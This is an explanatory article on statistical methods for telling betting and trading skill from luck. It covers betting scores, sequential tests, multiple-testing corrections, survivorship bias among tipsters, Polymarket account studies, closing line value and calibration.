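*Are You Good or Just Up?* argues that a trader with a well-reasoned explanation of what the market is missing can learn from a small number of successful trades. In Bayesian terms, the explanation raises the prior probability of skill. If 20% rather than 5% of bettors with a similar explanation are skilled, the record of +15% over 100 bets makes skill 48% likely instead of 16%.

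Nearly every losing bettor has an explanation too, so an explanation deserves weight only if others of its kind have usually been right and the bettor wrote it down before seeing the results. It helps if the explanation also leads to predictions that the bettor can check without waiting for profits. Kaunitz and colleagues, for example, could use old results to check whether bookmakers' average odds predicted outcomes accurately. This support matters because their 672 bets alone would have failed a 5% significance test.

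### Checking every day

The ordinary test assumes that the number of bets was fixed in advance. Someone who checks the record every day and stops when it looks good is more likely to mistake luck for skill. Over 100 fair even-money bets, a bettor has an 18% chance of finishing at least 10 units ahead but a 32% chance of being that far ahead at some point. About 92% of such bettors will be in profit at some point.

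A break-even bettor who tests the record at the 5% level after every 100 bets, up to 1,000, will pass at least once about 17% of the time. If the betting and testing continue indefinitely, the bettor is certain to pass eventually. The choice of when to stop can therefore make a record misleading even when every bet in it is genuine. A tipster who publishes results at the end of a good month, or restarts the count after a bad one, creates the same problem.

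The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the number of bets in advance and testing once. But this takes more bets than necessary if the answer is obvious early, and few people can ignore their profits for 2,500 bets.

### Betting scores

Another solution is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. Shafer (2019), in *The language of betting as a strategy for statistical and scientific communication*, proposes testing a hypothesis by betting against it. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar, bets at prices that would be fair if the hypothesis were true, and never risks more than the current total. The betting score is that total.

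If the null is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*. A score of 20 is therefore significant at the 5% level whenever it occurs. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. An ordinary 5% test is also a bet of this kind, but it pays either 20 dollars or nothing.

Value bettors can calculate the score from their own logs. If the null is that no bet is better than break-even, a bankroll that starts at one dollar and follows the Kelly formula is a betting score. A full Kelly stake multiplies the bankroll by *p*/*q* after a win and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) after a loss. These are also the ratios that show how much more likely each result was under the model than at the break-even probability. Here are five invented bets:

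| Odds | Implied probability | Model probability | Result | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 47.6% | 52% | Won | 1.092 | 1.09 |
| 2.30 | 43.5% | 48% | Lost | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 85% | Won | 1.063 | 1.07 |
| 10.00 | 10% | 15% | Lost | 0.944 | 1.01 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 55% | Won | 1.100 | 1.11 |

For the 60 bets at 2.10, each win multiplies the score by 1.092 and each loss by 0.916. After 34 wins and 26 losses the score is 2.06, well below 5. The bettor can keep updating this score with next month's bets, which an ordinary test wouldn't allow.

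If the model's 52% is right, the score reaches 20 within about 600 bets half the time and within about 1,100 bets 80% of the time. An ordinary test with 80% power needs about 800 bets, so being able to check the score at any time requires roughly 40% more bets for the same power.

The score also depends on the size of the imaginary stakes. As with real Kelly stakes, an overconfident model can make them so large that the total shrinks even if the bets are profitable. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the right stake, like the right sample size, depends on the size of the expected effect, and that the tester has to choose the stake before seeing the outcome. A bettor who blends the model with the market should therefore use the blended probability as *p*, which usually gives smaller stakes.

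Multiplying the results together also requires each bet to finish before the next one begins. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that the simple product isn't valid when forecasts look more than one period ahead. Prediction-market contracts that take months to settle have the same problem. The tester can solve it by keeping an imaginary cash account, staking only cash that isn't tied up in open contracts, and counting each payout only when the contract settles.

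### Stopping early for failure

A tester may also want a rule for giving up on a bettor. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, provides one by setting a lower limit as well as an upper one. Lorden (1980) illustrates the test with a box of red and white marbles, 55% of one colour and 45% of the other. A tester who draws marbles until one colour is 11 ahead misidentifies the majority colour 9.9% of the time and needs 88 marbles on average. A test with a fixed sample size would need 164 for the same accuracy.

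For a bettor at even odds who claims an ROI of 5%, the score starts at 1, rises by 5% after each win and falls by 5% after each loss. The tester accepts the claim if the score reaches 16 and rejects it if the score falls to 0.21, which keeps false positives near 5% and power near 80%. This sequential test takes about 1,500 bets on average if the claim is true, 1,100 if the bettor breaks even and 480 if the bettor loses 4%. It can run much longer than its average, while the fixed test always takes 2,500 bets.

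Some betting records have a fixed end, such as the last day of a season. According to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), betting scores often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how the stakes should change to meet a deadline, and cites a result that some fixed-size tests can allow continuous checking without losing any power.

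*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) recalculates the stake after every round from the number of rounds left and the growth still needed. Suppose a tester has two coin tosses to turn $1 into $1.33. The best plan is to stake a third of the dollar on the first toss and stop if it wins. If it loses, the tester stakes the remaining 67 cents on the second toss. With a fair coin, this plan reaches the target three times out of four, which is exactly the 1/*k* limit for *k* = 4/3. One time in four the tester loses everything, so these stakes are suitable only for tests with imaginary money.

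Small differences are still hard to detect when results are checked continuously. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) tested FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against Las Vegas odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, using an interval that stays valid at every point in time. The odds were more accurate, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

### When a record fails the test

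A failed test doesn't show that the bettor has no skill, because the test may have had little power. In a 2004 challenge that Ethier describes, two shooters threw dice 500 times and got 74 sevens, where fair dice average 83. Fair dice would give 74 or fewer 14% of the time, so the shooters failed. But if they could hold sevens to a long-run rate of 74 in 500, they would have passed only 29% of the time. They would have needed about 2,400 throws to pass 80% of the time.

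The longer a betting record is, the smaller the edge that a failure to profit can rule out. If a bettor breaks even over 100 bets at even odds, the 95% interval for the true ROI is −20% to +20%, so almost any plausible edge is still possible. If the bettor breaks even over 10,000 such bets, the interval is −2% to +2%, which is enough to reject a claimed 5% edge but not a true ROI of 1%.

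## Allowing for the many strategies and bettors that were tried

About one break-even record in twenty passes a 5% significance test, so a search through many records will usually turn up a false success. If a bettor tries 20 independent variants of a rule and none has an edge, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Over 300 near-even bets, the standard error of the ROI is 5.8 points, and the best of the 20 variants shows an average return of about +11%, which is above the 9.5% a single rule needs to pass.

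If the bettor had named that variant in advance, +11% over 300 bets would be fair evidence of an edge, but luck alone would produce that result as the best of 20 variants. The betting log looks the same in both cases, so anyone judging the record needs to know how many variants the bettor tried.

The number of variants tried is often larger than the bettor remembers. Five thresholds, four leagues and three limits on the odds make 60 variants, and 60 independent tests at the 5% level give a 95% chance of at least one false pass. Software makes such searches quick. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) examined trading strategies that a language-model agent had found by searching past data. The best one had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.37 on the data used for the search and −0.23 on later data. The problem was already visible in the search data. A standard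 check split that data in many ways, and in 80% of the splits the best variant on one part did worse than the typical variant on the rest.

Variants of one rule usually share most of their bets, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the ROIs of the 20 variants have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one false pass falls from 64% to about 19%, roughly the same as for four independent rules. The best variant's ROI is then about +5% on average.

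### What the corrections cost

The usual corrections use p-values. A record's p-value is the chance that a break-even bettor would do at least as well by luck. It is unrelated to the model probability *p*.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 variants, a p-value has to be below 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the ROI needed to pass over 300 near-even bets from 9.5% to 16.2%. This keeps the chance of any false pass at 5% or less, but real edges take longer to prove. A rule with a true ROI of 5% needs about 5,300 even-money bets for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 2,500 if it is the only rule tested.

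Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, *N*, the next with 5% divided by *N* − 1, and so on until one fails. Every rule that passes under Bonferroni also passes under Holm.

A third approach accepts some false passes but limits their share. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of passes that are false. To hold it at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives the *i*-th smallest p-value a limit of 5% × *i*/*N*. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then passes that rule and every rule with a smaller p-value. Here are the limits for five invented rules:

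| Rule | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 1.2% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| C | 2.0% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| D | 3.0% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| E | 40% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Without a correction, rules A to D pass. Only A passes under Bonferroni, A and B pass under Holm, and all four pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg false discovery rate method. Benjamini–Hochberg can allow too many false passes when the tests depend on each other in certain ways. The safer Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, which is 2.28 for five rules, and would pass only A.

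The methods differ more in a big search. Suppose 1,000 bettors each place 2,500 even-money bets. Fifty have a true ROI of 5% and the rest have a true ROI of zero.

| Correction | ROI needed to pass | Skilled bettors who pass, out of 50 | Break-even bettors who pass, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 40 | 48 |
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 6.5% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni | 7.8% | 4 | 0.05 |

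Without a correction, more than half of the bettors who pass the test do so by luck. The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all of these but misses 46 of the 50 skilled bettors. Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense for a shortlist that will be tested again, and Bonferroni makes more sense for someone about to stake a lot of money on one bettor. A corrected test also rejects strategies that probably work. *What survives honest evaluation?* gives the example of time-series momentum, a well-documented trading strategy that returned 55% over nine years of held-out data. That return was only about 1.5 standard errors above zero, too little to pass even an uncorrected test.

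A bettor who still has all the variants can avoid these formulas by simulating the search. They draw random results for every match from the fair probabilities, apply all 20 variants to them, and record the best ROI. After 10,000 repetitions, the variant that did best on the real results passes if its ROI beats 95% of the recorded ROIs. The simulation already accounts for overlap between the variants, because they are all applied to the same simulated matches. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues for the same benchmark in finance, the best of all the backtests tried, and cites White's Reality Check and a later test by Hansen as the classical methods.

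### A review of 628 spread-betting strategies

Researchers also try many strategies, so a published literature can contain the same bias as one bettor's spreadsheet. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) collected 628 tests of simple betting strategies from 46 papers covering more than 40 years. All the tests concern point spreads, where the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start so that each side of the bet has about a 50% chance of winning. At the standard odds of −110, a bettor has to win 52.4% of bets to break even. Typical strategies were to back every home team, every underdog, or every team that had just had a week off.

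For each strategy, the review calculated *z*, the number of standard errors between the observed win rate and a benchmark. A benchmark of 50% tests whether the strategy differs from coin tossing, and one of 52.4% tests whether it makes money. If a strategy had an unusually low win rate, the review tested betting against it, so every idea had two ways to succeed.

More than half of the strategies were profitable in the data the researchers used. On an ordinary single test, 18% differed significantly from coin tossing and 7% were significantly profitable. Three papers supplied 40% of those profitable results.

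None of the papers had adjusted for the number of tests. With 628 tests, Bonferroni requires a *z* of 3.95, or 4.11 if researchers ran twice as many tests as they published. This is too strict because many of the strategies were nearly identical, such as backing home underdogs with a spread of 8.5 points and then 9. Vandenbruaene and colleagues kept only one version of each strategy per competition, which left 85. Bonferroni, Holm and the Benjamini–Yekutieli method all gave a threshold of 3 or more. Even 20 tests would require a *z* slightly above 3 under Bonferroni, so Vandenbruaene and colleagues recommend 3 as a general rule.

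With that hurdle, 3% of the strategies still differed from coin tossing, but none was significantly profitable. A strategy with 1,000 bets at −110 would have to win 57.1% of them to clear the hurdle, compared with 55.0% if it were the only strategy tested.

The results suggest a few small, real biases and many chance findings. Bets on underdogs against the spread won more than half the time in 20 of 22 tests, which is hard to attribute to luck, but the advantage was usually too small to cover the bookmaker's charge. Betting on home underdogs in the National Football League (NFL) was significantly profitable between 1973 and 1987, but in later periods these bets won less than half the time. In one study, bets on home underdogs in playoff games won more than 70% of the time, but other researchers found no sign that playoff home teams did better than chance in a large sample of basketball games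 or in later NFL seasons.

Profitability also fell as samples grew. The strategies with the most bets were unprofitable, and most of the apparent winners came from small samples. Luck would produce this pattern because short records vary more, whereas a real edge would not be expected to shrink as the sample grows. The literature also contained far fewer values of *z* between 0 and 1 than chance would give, which suggests that researchers or journals left out unremarkable results.

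The review covers mechanical strategies and excludes statistical models, which limits its use for judging a value-betting rule. It also excludes strategies that rely on getting better spreads from several bookmakers. A hurdle of 3 will also miss small edges, since a strategy with a true ROI of 5% needs about 5,400 bets at −110 for an 80% chance of clearing it. Successful bettors may keep their methods secret, although Vandenbruaene and colleagues doubt that many profitable strategies could have escaped notice for so long.

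### Tipsters who survive

Searching through many bettors has the same effect as searching through many rules. Of 1,000 bettors with a true ROI of −5%, about 23 will have an ROI above +15% after 100 even-money bets, and the best ROI in the group will be about +27% on average. If those 23 each place another 100 bets, about seven will make a profit and probably none or one will exceed +15% again.

Tipsters add to the problem because the unsuccessful ones disappear. Suppose the 1,000 bettors all sell tips, and everyone who is behind after 100 bets closes the account. About 310 remain, with an average ROI of +6%. Their records are genuine, but customers who follow them will lose 5% of their stakes on average. One person can create the same effect by opening eight accounts and deleting all but the best, which will show an ROI of +9% on average even though the expected ROI is −5%.

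A buyer should therefore ask when the account started, whether the seller has run others, and how many tipsters on the same site have stopped. A study of past winners should also report how many dropped out. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) does this for Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange with public accounts. It ranked accounts by how far prices moved in their favour after they traded. Among accounts with at least 100 orders in both an earlier and a later period, the rankings from the two periods had a correlation of 0.52. That figure would mean little if most of the top accounts from the earlier period had stopped trading, but 91.3% of the 231 accounts in the top tenth traded again.

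### The split-half check

The most practical way to test a selected group is to choose it on one half of the data and judge it on the other:

1. Write down which bettors count and the minimum number of events they need, without looking at profits.
2. Divide each bettor's events into an earlier and a later half, keeping all bets on the same event together.
3. Test every bettor on the earlier half and list those who pass.
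4. Apply the same test to the later half, for the listed bettors and for everyone else. Report how many of the listed bettors stopped betting.
5. Compare the two pass rates with each other and with the 5% that luck would give.

Splitting the events by date tests whether an edge lasts, while a random split tests only whether there was an edge over the period as a whole. An edge that disappeared halfway through can still show up in both halves of a random split.

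The check works poorly on short records. The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 bettors, where 50 have a true ROI of 5%, 950 have a true ROI of −4%, and the test asks whether they beat −4%:

| | 100 bets in each half | 1,000 bets in each half |
|---|---|---|
| Bettors who pass on the earlier half | 59 | 92 |
| Skilled bettors among them | 11 | 44 |
| Share of them who pass again on the later half | 8% | 45% |
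| Share of all other bettors who pass on the later half | 6% | 6% |

With 100 bets in each half, the selected group barely does better than the rest, even though it contains 11 skilled bettors. With 1,000, it clearly does better. About half of the bettors selected on the earlier half were still selected by luck, but 39 of the 42 who pass in both halves are skilled.

The share of selected bettors who pass again also gives a lower limit on the share who have skill. If unskilled bettors pass 5% of the time and skilled ones always pass, a repeat rate of 45% implies that 42% are skilled. Skilled bettors sometimes fail, so the true share is higher.

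### Polymarket accounts with the direction of their bets randomised

Gomez-Cram's team tested Polymarket accounts by randomising whether each one bought or sold. Nechepurenko explains that the team flipped all of an account's trades on one event together. An account that bet on Trump to win and on Harris to lose had in effect made one bet, and flipping the two trades separately would have counted it as two.

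The full results were:

| Group | Share of accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Profit in the top 5% of the account's simulations |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | Made money, but not significantly |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Lost money, but not significantly |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | Profit in the bottom 5% of the simulations |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Identified separately by their trading pattern |

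On Polymarket, 69% of all gains went to accounts whose profits this test can't distinguish from luck.

The 54,477 skilled winners are 3.14% of all the accounts. That is below the 5% that chance would give, but it doesn't show that nobody has skill, because the total includes accounts with too few bets to pass the test. For example, someone who bet on four events can't pass. There are only 16 ways to flip four bets, so even a perfect record would come up by luck one time in 16, or 6.25%. For this reason, the main analysis covers accounts with at least ten events.

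"Lucky" means only that the test found no proof of skill. Nechepurenko discusses three accounts that placed large bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him in January 2026. The test classed them as lucky winners because a result from one event can never be significant. Gomez-Cram's team looked for insiders with a separate rule. It flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week of an event, bet at least $1,000 on it alone, made at least $1,000 and then became inactive. Nobody has checked how many of those were ordinary newcomers who won one bet.

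Of the selected accounts, 44% passed again on a random set of events held back for the purpose, compared with around 10% for mutual fund managers. By the calculation above, at least 41% of the selected accounts had skill. Up to 59% may have passed by luck, so an account's label alone is not a good enough reason to follow it.

### Profits from timing

*Whether Is Not When*, a study of Polymarket's geopolitical contracts, tests a narrower ability. It separates profit earned by predicting whether an event will happen from profit earned by predicting when.

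One of its examples is the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, a contract on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. These prices implied a 27% chance (20/75) that a strike would come by the end of February if one came by the end of the year. Someone who bought 100 of the February contracts made $80. The study attributes $6.67 of that to knowing that there would be a strike (27% of the 25-cent rise in the December contract, times 100) and $73.33 to knowing that it would come so soon. If the strike had happened in May, the same buyer would have gained $6.67 for knowing that there would be a strike and lost $26.67 on timing, for an overall loss of $20.

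The study then flipped the direction of each account's bets 2,000 times, treating all the deadlines for one question as a single event. About 1,030 of the 13,241 accounts tested for timing passed, but luck would explain up to 660 of them. This is why the earlier estimate was that only 1.4% to 3.8% had skill.

In the study's split-half check, 22.5% of the selected accounts passed again, compared with 9.0% of the others. The lower limit on the share with skill is about 18%.

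Accounts that passed the test on at least ten questions traded a median of $120,000, against $30,000 for other accounts. They did 62% of their volume by posting offers and waiting, compared with 36% for the others. Adding their recent buying to the current price did not improve forecasts of whether an event would happen within three days.

### What each test counts as skill

These studies give different shares of skilled accounts partly because they measure different things. The loosest definition of skill is in an article by the mathematician Mike Orkin in Chance, a statistics magazine. Orkin analysed a fantasy sports game in which players had to predict two events correctly to win, so a guesser would win 25% of the time. Of the 1,460 players with at least 20 entries, 50 won significantly more often than that, even after a Bonferroni correction lowered the p-value threshold to 0.0034%. The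 best of them won 197 of 473 entries, or 42%.

To count as skilled, Orkin's players only had to beat guessing, not the price, so a skilled player could still lose money. One lost $2,180.80 over 1,434 plays. In another of Orkin's examples, a bet on four outcomes pays 10 to 1. A guesser wins 6.25% of the time and loses 31 cents per dollar on average, while a player who wins 8% of the time is skilled but still loses 12 cents.

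There is also reason to doubt Orkin's benchmark. No player had a losing record with a p-value below 1.2%, although roughly ten of 1,460 random guessers should have. Perhaps the events on offer were easier to predict than coin tosses, or players who lost early gave up before their twentieth entry and so were left out of the data.

The direction-flipping tests use real prices, so a trader must make money to pass them, not just win often. But they also reward a trader for getting a good price. Someone who buys at 43 cents when the fair price is 44 gains a cent on average without knowing anything about the event, and the flipped trade loses a cent. Della Vedova, in a paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, separated profit from picking winners and profit from getting good prices in 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winner 51.3% of the time and lost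 money, while automated traders picked no better than a coin toss and made $133 million. No type of trader was more accurate than the prices implied. Akey and colleagues also found that successful Polymarket traders tend to post offers and unsuccessful ones tend to accept them.

| Test | What the account has to beat | What else can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Orkin's article in Chance | The win rate of a guesser | A bettor who wins often at bad prices |
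| Gomez-Cram's team | Its own bets with the direction randomised | Good execution, inside information |
| *Whether Is Not When* | The same, for timing profits only | Good execution, inside information about dates |

A test of persistence has to measure profit, because betting habits persist too. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that accounts that had bought many cheap contracts on outsiders tended to keep buying them. But these accounts earned about the same returns as other buyers of outsiders, so the habit was little help in predicting who would win or lose.

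### Copying profitable accounts

If past winners have skill that others can use, copying their bets should pay. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) tests this on Polymarket. Its initial screen required an account to have at least 20 settled events, a win rate of at least 65% and winnings at least 1.2 times its losses over the previous 180 days, and to meet similar limits over the last 90 days. Jia and Sun warn that passing the screen doesn't establish skill. An account that buys only favourites at 90 cents can easily win more than 65% of its bets.

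They also checked statistical tests on simulated accounts. When the tests treated linked events as independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the passes were false. When the tests allowed for the links and used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, at most 0.6% were false.

Jia and Sun followed 1,101 accounts from week to week. An account that made money in one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money in the next. Much of this difference came from accounts with no profit or loss in the earlier week, probably because many of them were idle and stayed idle. Knowing the previous week's result reduced the squared error of the forecasts by 7.5% with those accounts included and by less than 1% without them.

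The copying test ran from October 13 to 24, 2026. The system bought within five minutes of the original trade and paid at most 5 cents more. The copied accounts did not have to pass the full screen. In paper trading against real order books, 283 purchases costing $693 made a profit of $44.18, an ROI of 6.4%. One bet on the price of the cryptocurrency ether earned $56.07, and without it the paper trades would have lost $11.89. The real-money version skipped that bet because of a data check and lost $3.04 on 20 purchases costing $20.36.

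A loss of 15% over 20 bets is well within one standard error of zero, which is about 20 points here, so the live result is very weak evidence on whether copying can work. The prices are more informative. The paper account paid an average of 1 cent per contract more than the account it was copying, and 13 of the 20 live purchases also cost more than the original. One cent is 2% of the stake on a 50-cent contract and 10% on a 10-cent one. If the copied account had a true ROI of 5%, the extra cent would remove nearly half of the edge on the 50-cent contract and all of it on the 10-cent one. Followers also can't copy the profit that an account earns by posting offers and waiting, because they have to accept whatever price is left.

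## Evidence from closing prices and forecast accuracy

A bettor needs thousands of bets to tell skill from luck by profits alone. Prices move in much smaller steps than profits do, so a bettor who records them can learn more from 100 bets than the profits would show. The forecaster's probabilities are also useful evidence, including those for events the bettor did not bet on.

### Closing line value

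Closing line value (CLV) is the percentage by which the odds a bettor took exceed the fair closing odds, which are the last odds before the event starts, with the bookmaker's margin removed. "Line" is an American word for a bookmaker's price or handicap. Someone who takes 2.10 when the fair closing odds are 2.00 has a CLV of 2.10/2.00 − 1, or +5%. If the fair closing odds match the true probability, the CLV is the bet's expected value.

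Removing the margin from the closing odds makes a big difference to closing line value (CLV). In the invented betting log from the section on writing the rule, the bettor took 2.30 on match A and the odds closed at 2.22, so the bettor's odds were 3.6% higher than the closing odds. If the closing odds include a margin of 3.2%, the fair closing odds are about 2.29 and the CLV is only 0.4%.

The number of bets needed to detect an advantage is 6.2 × (standard deviation / advantage)², by the same reasoning as for ROI. At odds of 2.10, profit has a standard deviation of 105% of the stake, so detecting a true advantage of 2% takes about 17,000 bets. If CLV varies by 8% from bet to bet, detecting an average CLV of 2% takes about 100:

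| True advantage | CLV varies by 5% | CLV varies by 8% | CLV varies by 10% | From results at 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 155 bets | 400 bets | 620 bets | 68,000 bets |
| 2% | 40 bets | 100 bets | 155 bets | 17,000 bets |
| 3% | 17 bets | 44 bets | 70 bets | 7,600 bets |

Few published figures show how much closing line value (CLV) varies between bets. In *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, Buchdahl puts the variation at about 10% for bets near even money and suggests that as few as 50 bets may be enough to rule out luck. The article promotes a service that sells alerts about price changes, but its arithmetic is sound for a bettor with a CLV of around 5%.

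Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* provides a second estimate by comparing bookmakers' odds on 3,670 NBA games with the median closing odds. Whelan collected the odds at six times, from a day before each game to ten minutes before, and sorted them into ten equal groups by how far they beat the close. The best group made a profit of 11.4%. Since bets on these games lose about 4.5% on average, its odds were probably about 17% better than the closing odds. The second-best group's odds were 5% better. If the worst groups were as far below the close as the best ones were above it, the standard deviation of the gap between the odds and the closing odds was at least 8%.

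These figures cover every available price, and a bettor who picks only some of them may see more or less variation. Bettors can easily calculate the variation in their own bets from their logs. Bets on the same match, or affected by the same news, tend to have similar CLVs, so they should count as one group, as they do in the bootstrap.

Whelan argues that beating the closing odds is a much weaker sign of success than many bettors believe. Of the five groups with positive CLV, three lost money and the second-best made only 0.2%. But Whelan measured CLV against closing odds that still included the bookmaker's margin. If bets at the closing odds lose 4.5%, bets at odds 5% better should make about 0.3%, which is close to what the second-best group earned. Under Buchdahl's definition, which removes the margin, that group's CLV would have been close to zero.

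The two authors disagree less about the facts than about the advice people take from them. A bettor who compares prices with the raw closing odds needs to beat them by about 4.7% to break even in this market, and many who quote a positive CLV beat them by less than that. Betting early doesn't guarantee a good price. Among bets at the odds available a day before the game, the best group made 16%, the worst lost 25%, and the average loss was 4.5%.

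### How accurate the closing price is

CLV is useful only if the closing price is close to the true probability. Data Golf tested this on golf bets by treating one bookmaker's closing odds, with the margin removed, as the true probabilities and using them to bet against other bookmakers' closing odds. The 1,902 bets with an expected value above 2% according to Pinnacle's odds had an expected return of 4.5% and returned 3.7%. The 4,989 bets chosen the same way from DraftKings' odds had an expected return of 5.6% but lost 4.1%. CLV is therefore more informative when measured against the closing odds of the most accurate bookmaker, which may not be the one that took the bet.

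Evidence from football also supports using Pinnacle's odds to estimate the fair price. *A view from the Pinnacle* reports a simulation over 14 seasons that bet at other bookmakers whenever their odds were better than the fair price implied by Pinnacle's odds shortly before closing. The 31,247 bets had an expected return of 3.8% and returned 3.6%. Average closing odds across many bookmakers are an alternative. Kaunitz and colleagues found that these averages closely predicted the share of winning bets, both for their own strategy and for bets picked at random.

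Some evidence from American sports casts doubt on the accuracy of closing prices. In *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, Moskowitz analysed more than 100,000 betting contracts over almost three decades in basketball, American football, baseball and ice hockey. Between opening and closing, prices tended to move in favour of teams with momentum, and the game results then completely reversed these moves. A bettor who backed these teams before the price moved would have had positive closing line value (CLV) but no real advantage. Bouchard (2019) studied more than 88,000 baseball games and found that the larger the move between opening and closing odds, the less accurate the closing odds were on average.

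Random errors in the closing price are mostly harmless because they average out over many bets and are already part of the variation in CLV, but systematic errors don't average out. If late bettors overrate the same teams as the bettor's model does, the bettor's CLVs will be too high, and a record of 10,000 bets will give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

Outsiders are a common source of systematic error in CLV because the fair price depends on how the bettor removes the margin. A bettor who got 7.50 on the tennis outsider that closed at 7.00 has a CLV of about +3% under proportional scaling and −12% under the power method. Given the bias that Hegarty and Whelan found in home, draw and away odds, bettors who back football outsiders shouldn't use proportional scaling to calculate their CLV.

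A bettor can also have an advantage that never appears in the closing price. Buchdahl notes that bettors with original forecasting models may have no CLV at first, because the bookmaker hasn't yet learned to respond to their bets. Zero or negative CLV is therefore weaker evidence against a new kind of model than against a bettor who relies on finding outdated prices. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) treats closing odds as harder to beat than opening odds, because they already reflect traders' information.

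The opposite problem arises when the bettor's own money moves the price. Buchdahl describes 952 football bets placed at bookmakers whose odds were better than Pinnacle's. In 756 cases the bookmaker later cut its odds or left them unchanged, and the average fall was 3.94%. A statistical test ruled out luck, but bookmakers may have made some of these cuts because customers were taking the bets. On a thinly traded prediction market, a single large order can move the price for hours, so a price that moves in the buyer's favour right after the purchase is poor evidence of skill.

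Bettors on prediction markets also have to decide which price to use as the close. For a match, the price at kick-off works well. But *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some Kalshi contracts stay open for hours or days after the outcome is public. By then the price is near 0 or 100 cents, so comparing the purchase price with it just records the result. It is better to use the price at a set time before the news, such as one hour before the government publishes the inflation figure, for every contract of that type.

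A long record can show whether the closing price is accurate, because average CLV should match ROI if it is. If a bettor has an average CLV of 5% but only breaks even over 2,500 bets at even odds, the shortfall is 2.5 standard errors, and the most likely explanation is that the closing price is wrong.

### Calibration of the bets placed

To check the calibration of the bets placed, the bettor groups them by the model's probability, such as 50–55% and 55–60%, and compares the average probability in each group with the share of its bets that won.

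Checking calibration requires large groups of bets. With 200 bets near 50%, the standard error of the win rate is 3.5 percentage points, so a model that overstates its chances by 2 points can easily look perfect. Detecting a 2-point overstatement with 80% probability takes nearly 4,000 bets. Checking the calibration of placed bets is therefore no quicker than checking profit, but it shows where the errors are. For example, a model may be reliable on favourites and far too optimistic on outsiders.

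Data Golf found an apparent error of this kind in its own model for bets on which of two golfers will finish ahead. In more than 35,000 bets from 2021 and 2022, the model gave the golfers an average 57.0% chance of winning, but they won 55.1% of the time. Data Golf attributes the gap to how bookmakers choose the pairs, not to a general fault in the model. Bookmakers prefer pairs that they consider evenly matched, so when the model makes one golfer a clear favourite, that golfer's true chance usually lies between the model's estimate and the bookmaker's. For three-player bets, where the tournament sets most of the groups, the model's probabilities matched the results.

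The selection effect of a threshold rule comes on top of this. Grouping by stated expected value shows it more directly than grouping by probability. The next table is based on the returns that Data Golf reports for its model's bets at 11 bookmakers:

| Stated expected value | Bets, 2021 and 2022 | Average stated value | Actual ROI, 2021 | Actual ROI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 51,918 | 2.0% | −1.4% | −1.8% |
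| 5–10% | 14,626 | 7.0% | +0.1% | −0.9% |
| Over 10% | 5,904 | 15.0% | +8.5% | +4.5% |

The model ranked the bets in the right order but overstated their value by 3 to 10 points. A bettor with this log should not expect a profit from bets with a stated value of 7%. The same bet often appears at several bookmakers, so the number of independent results is smaller than the counts in the table.

Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has an edge. Suppose half of the golfers in a group have a true chance of 58% and the other half 62%. A bookmaker that tells them apart is a better forecaster than one that gives them all 60%, but both look perfectly calibrated when the results are grouped around 60%. Someone who copied an accurate market's fair probabilities would be well calibrated but would lose the margin on average.

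### Scoring the model against the market

A better test of forecasting skill scores the model and the market on the same events. It needs a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The Brier score for one outcome is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It rises far more for confident errors than the Brier score, which can't exceed 1. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one who gave it 50%.

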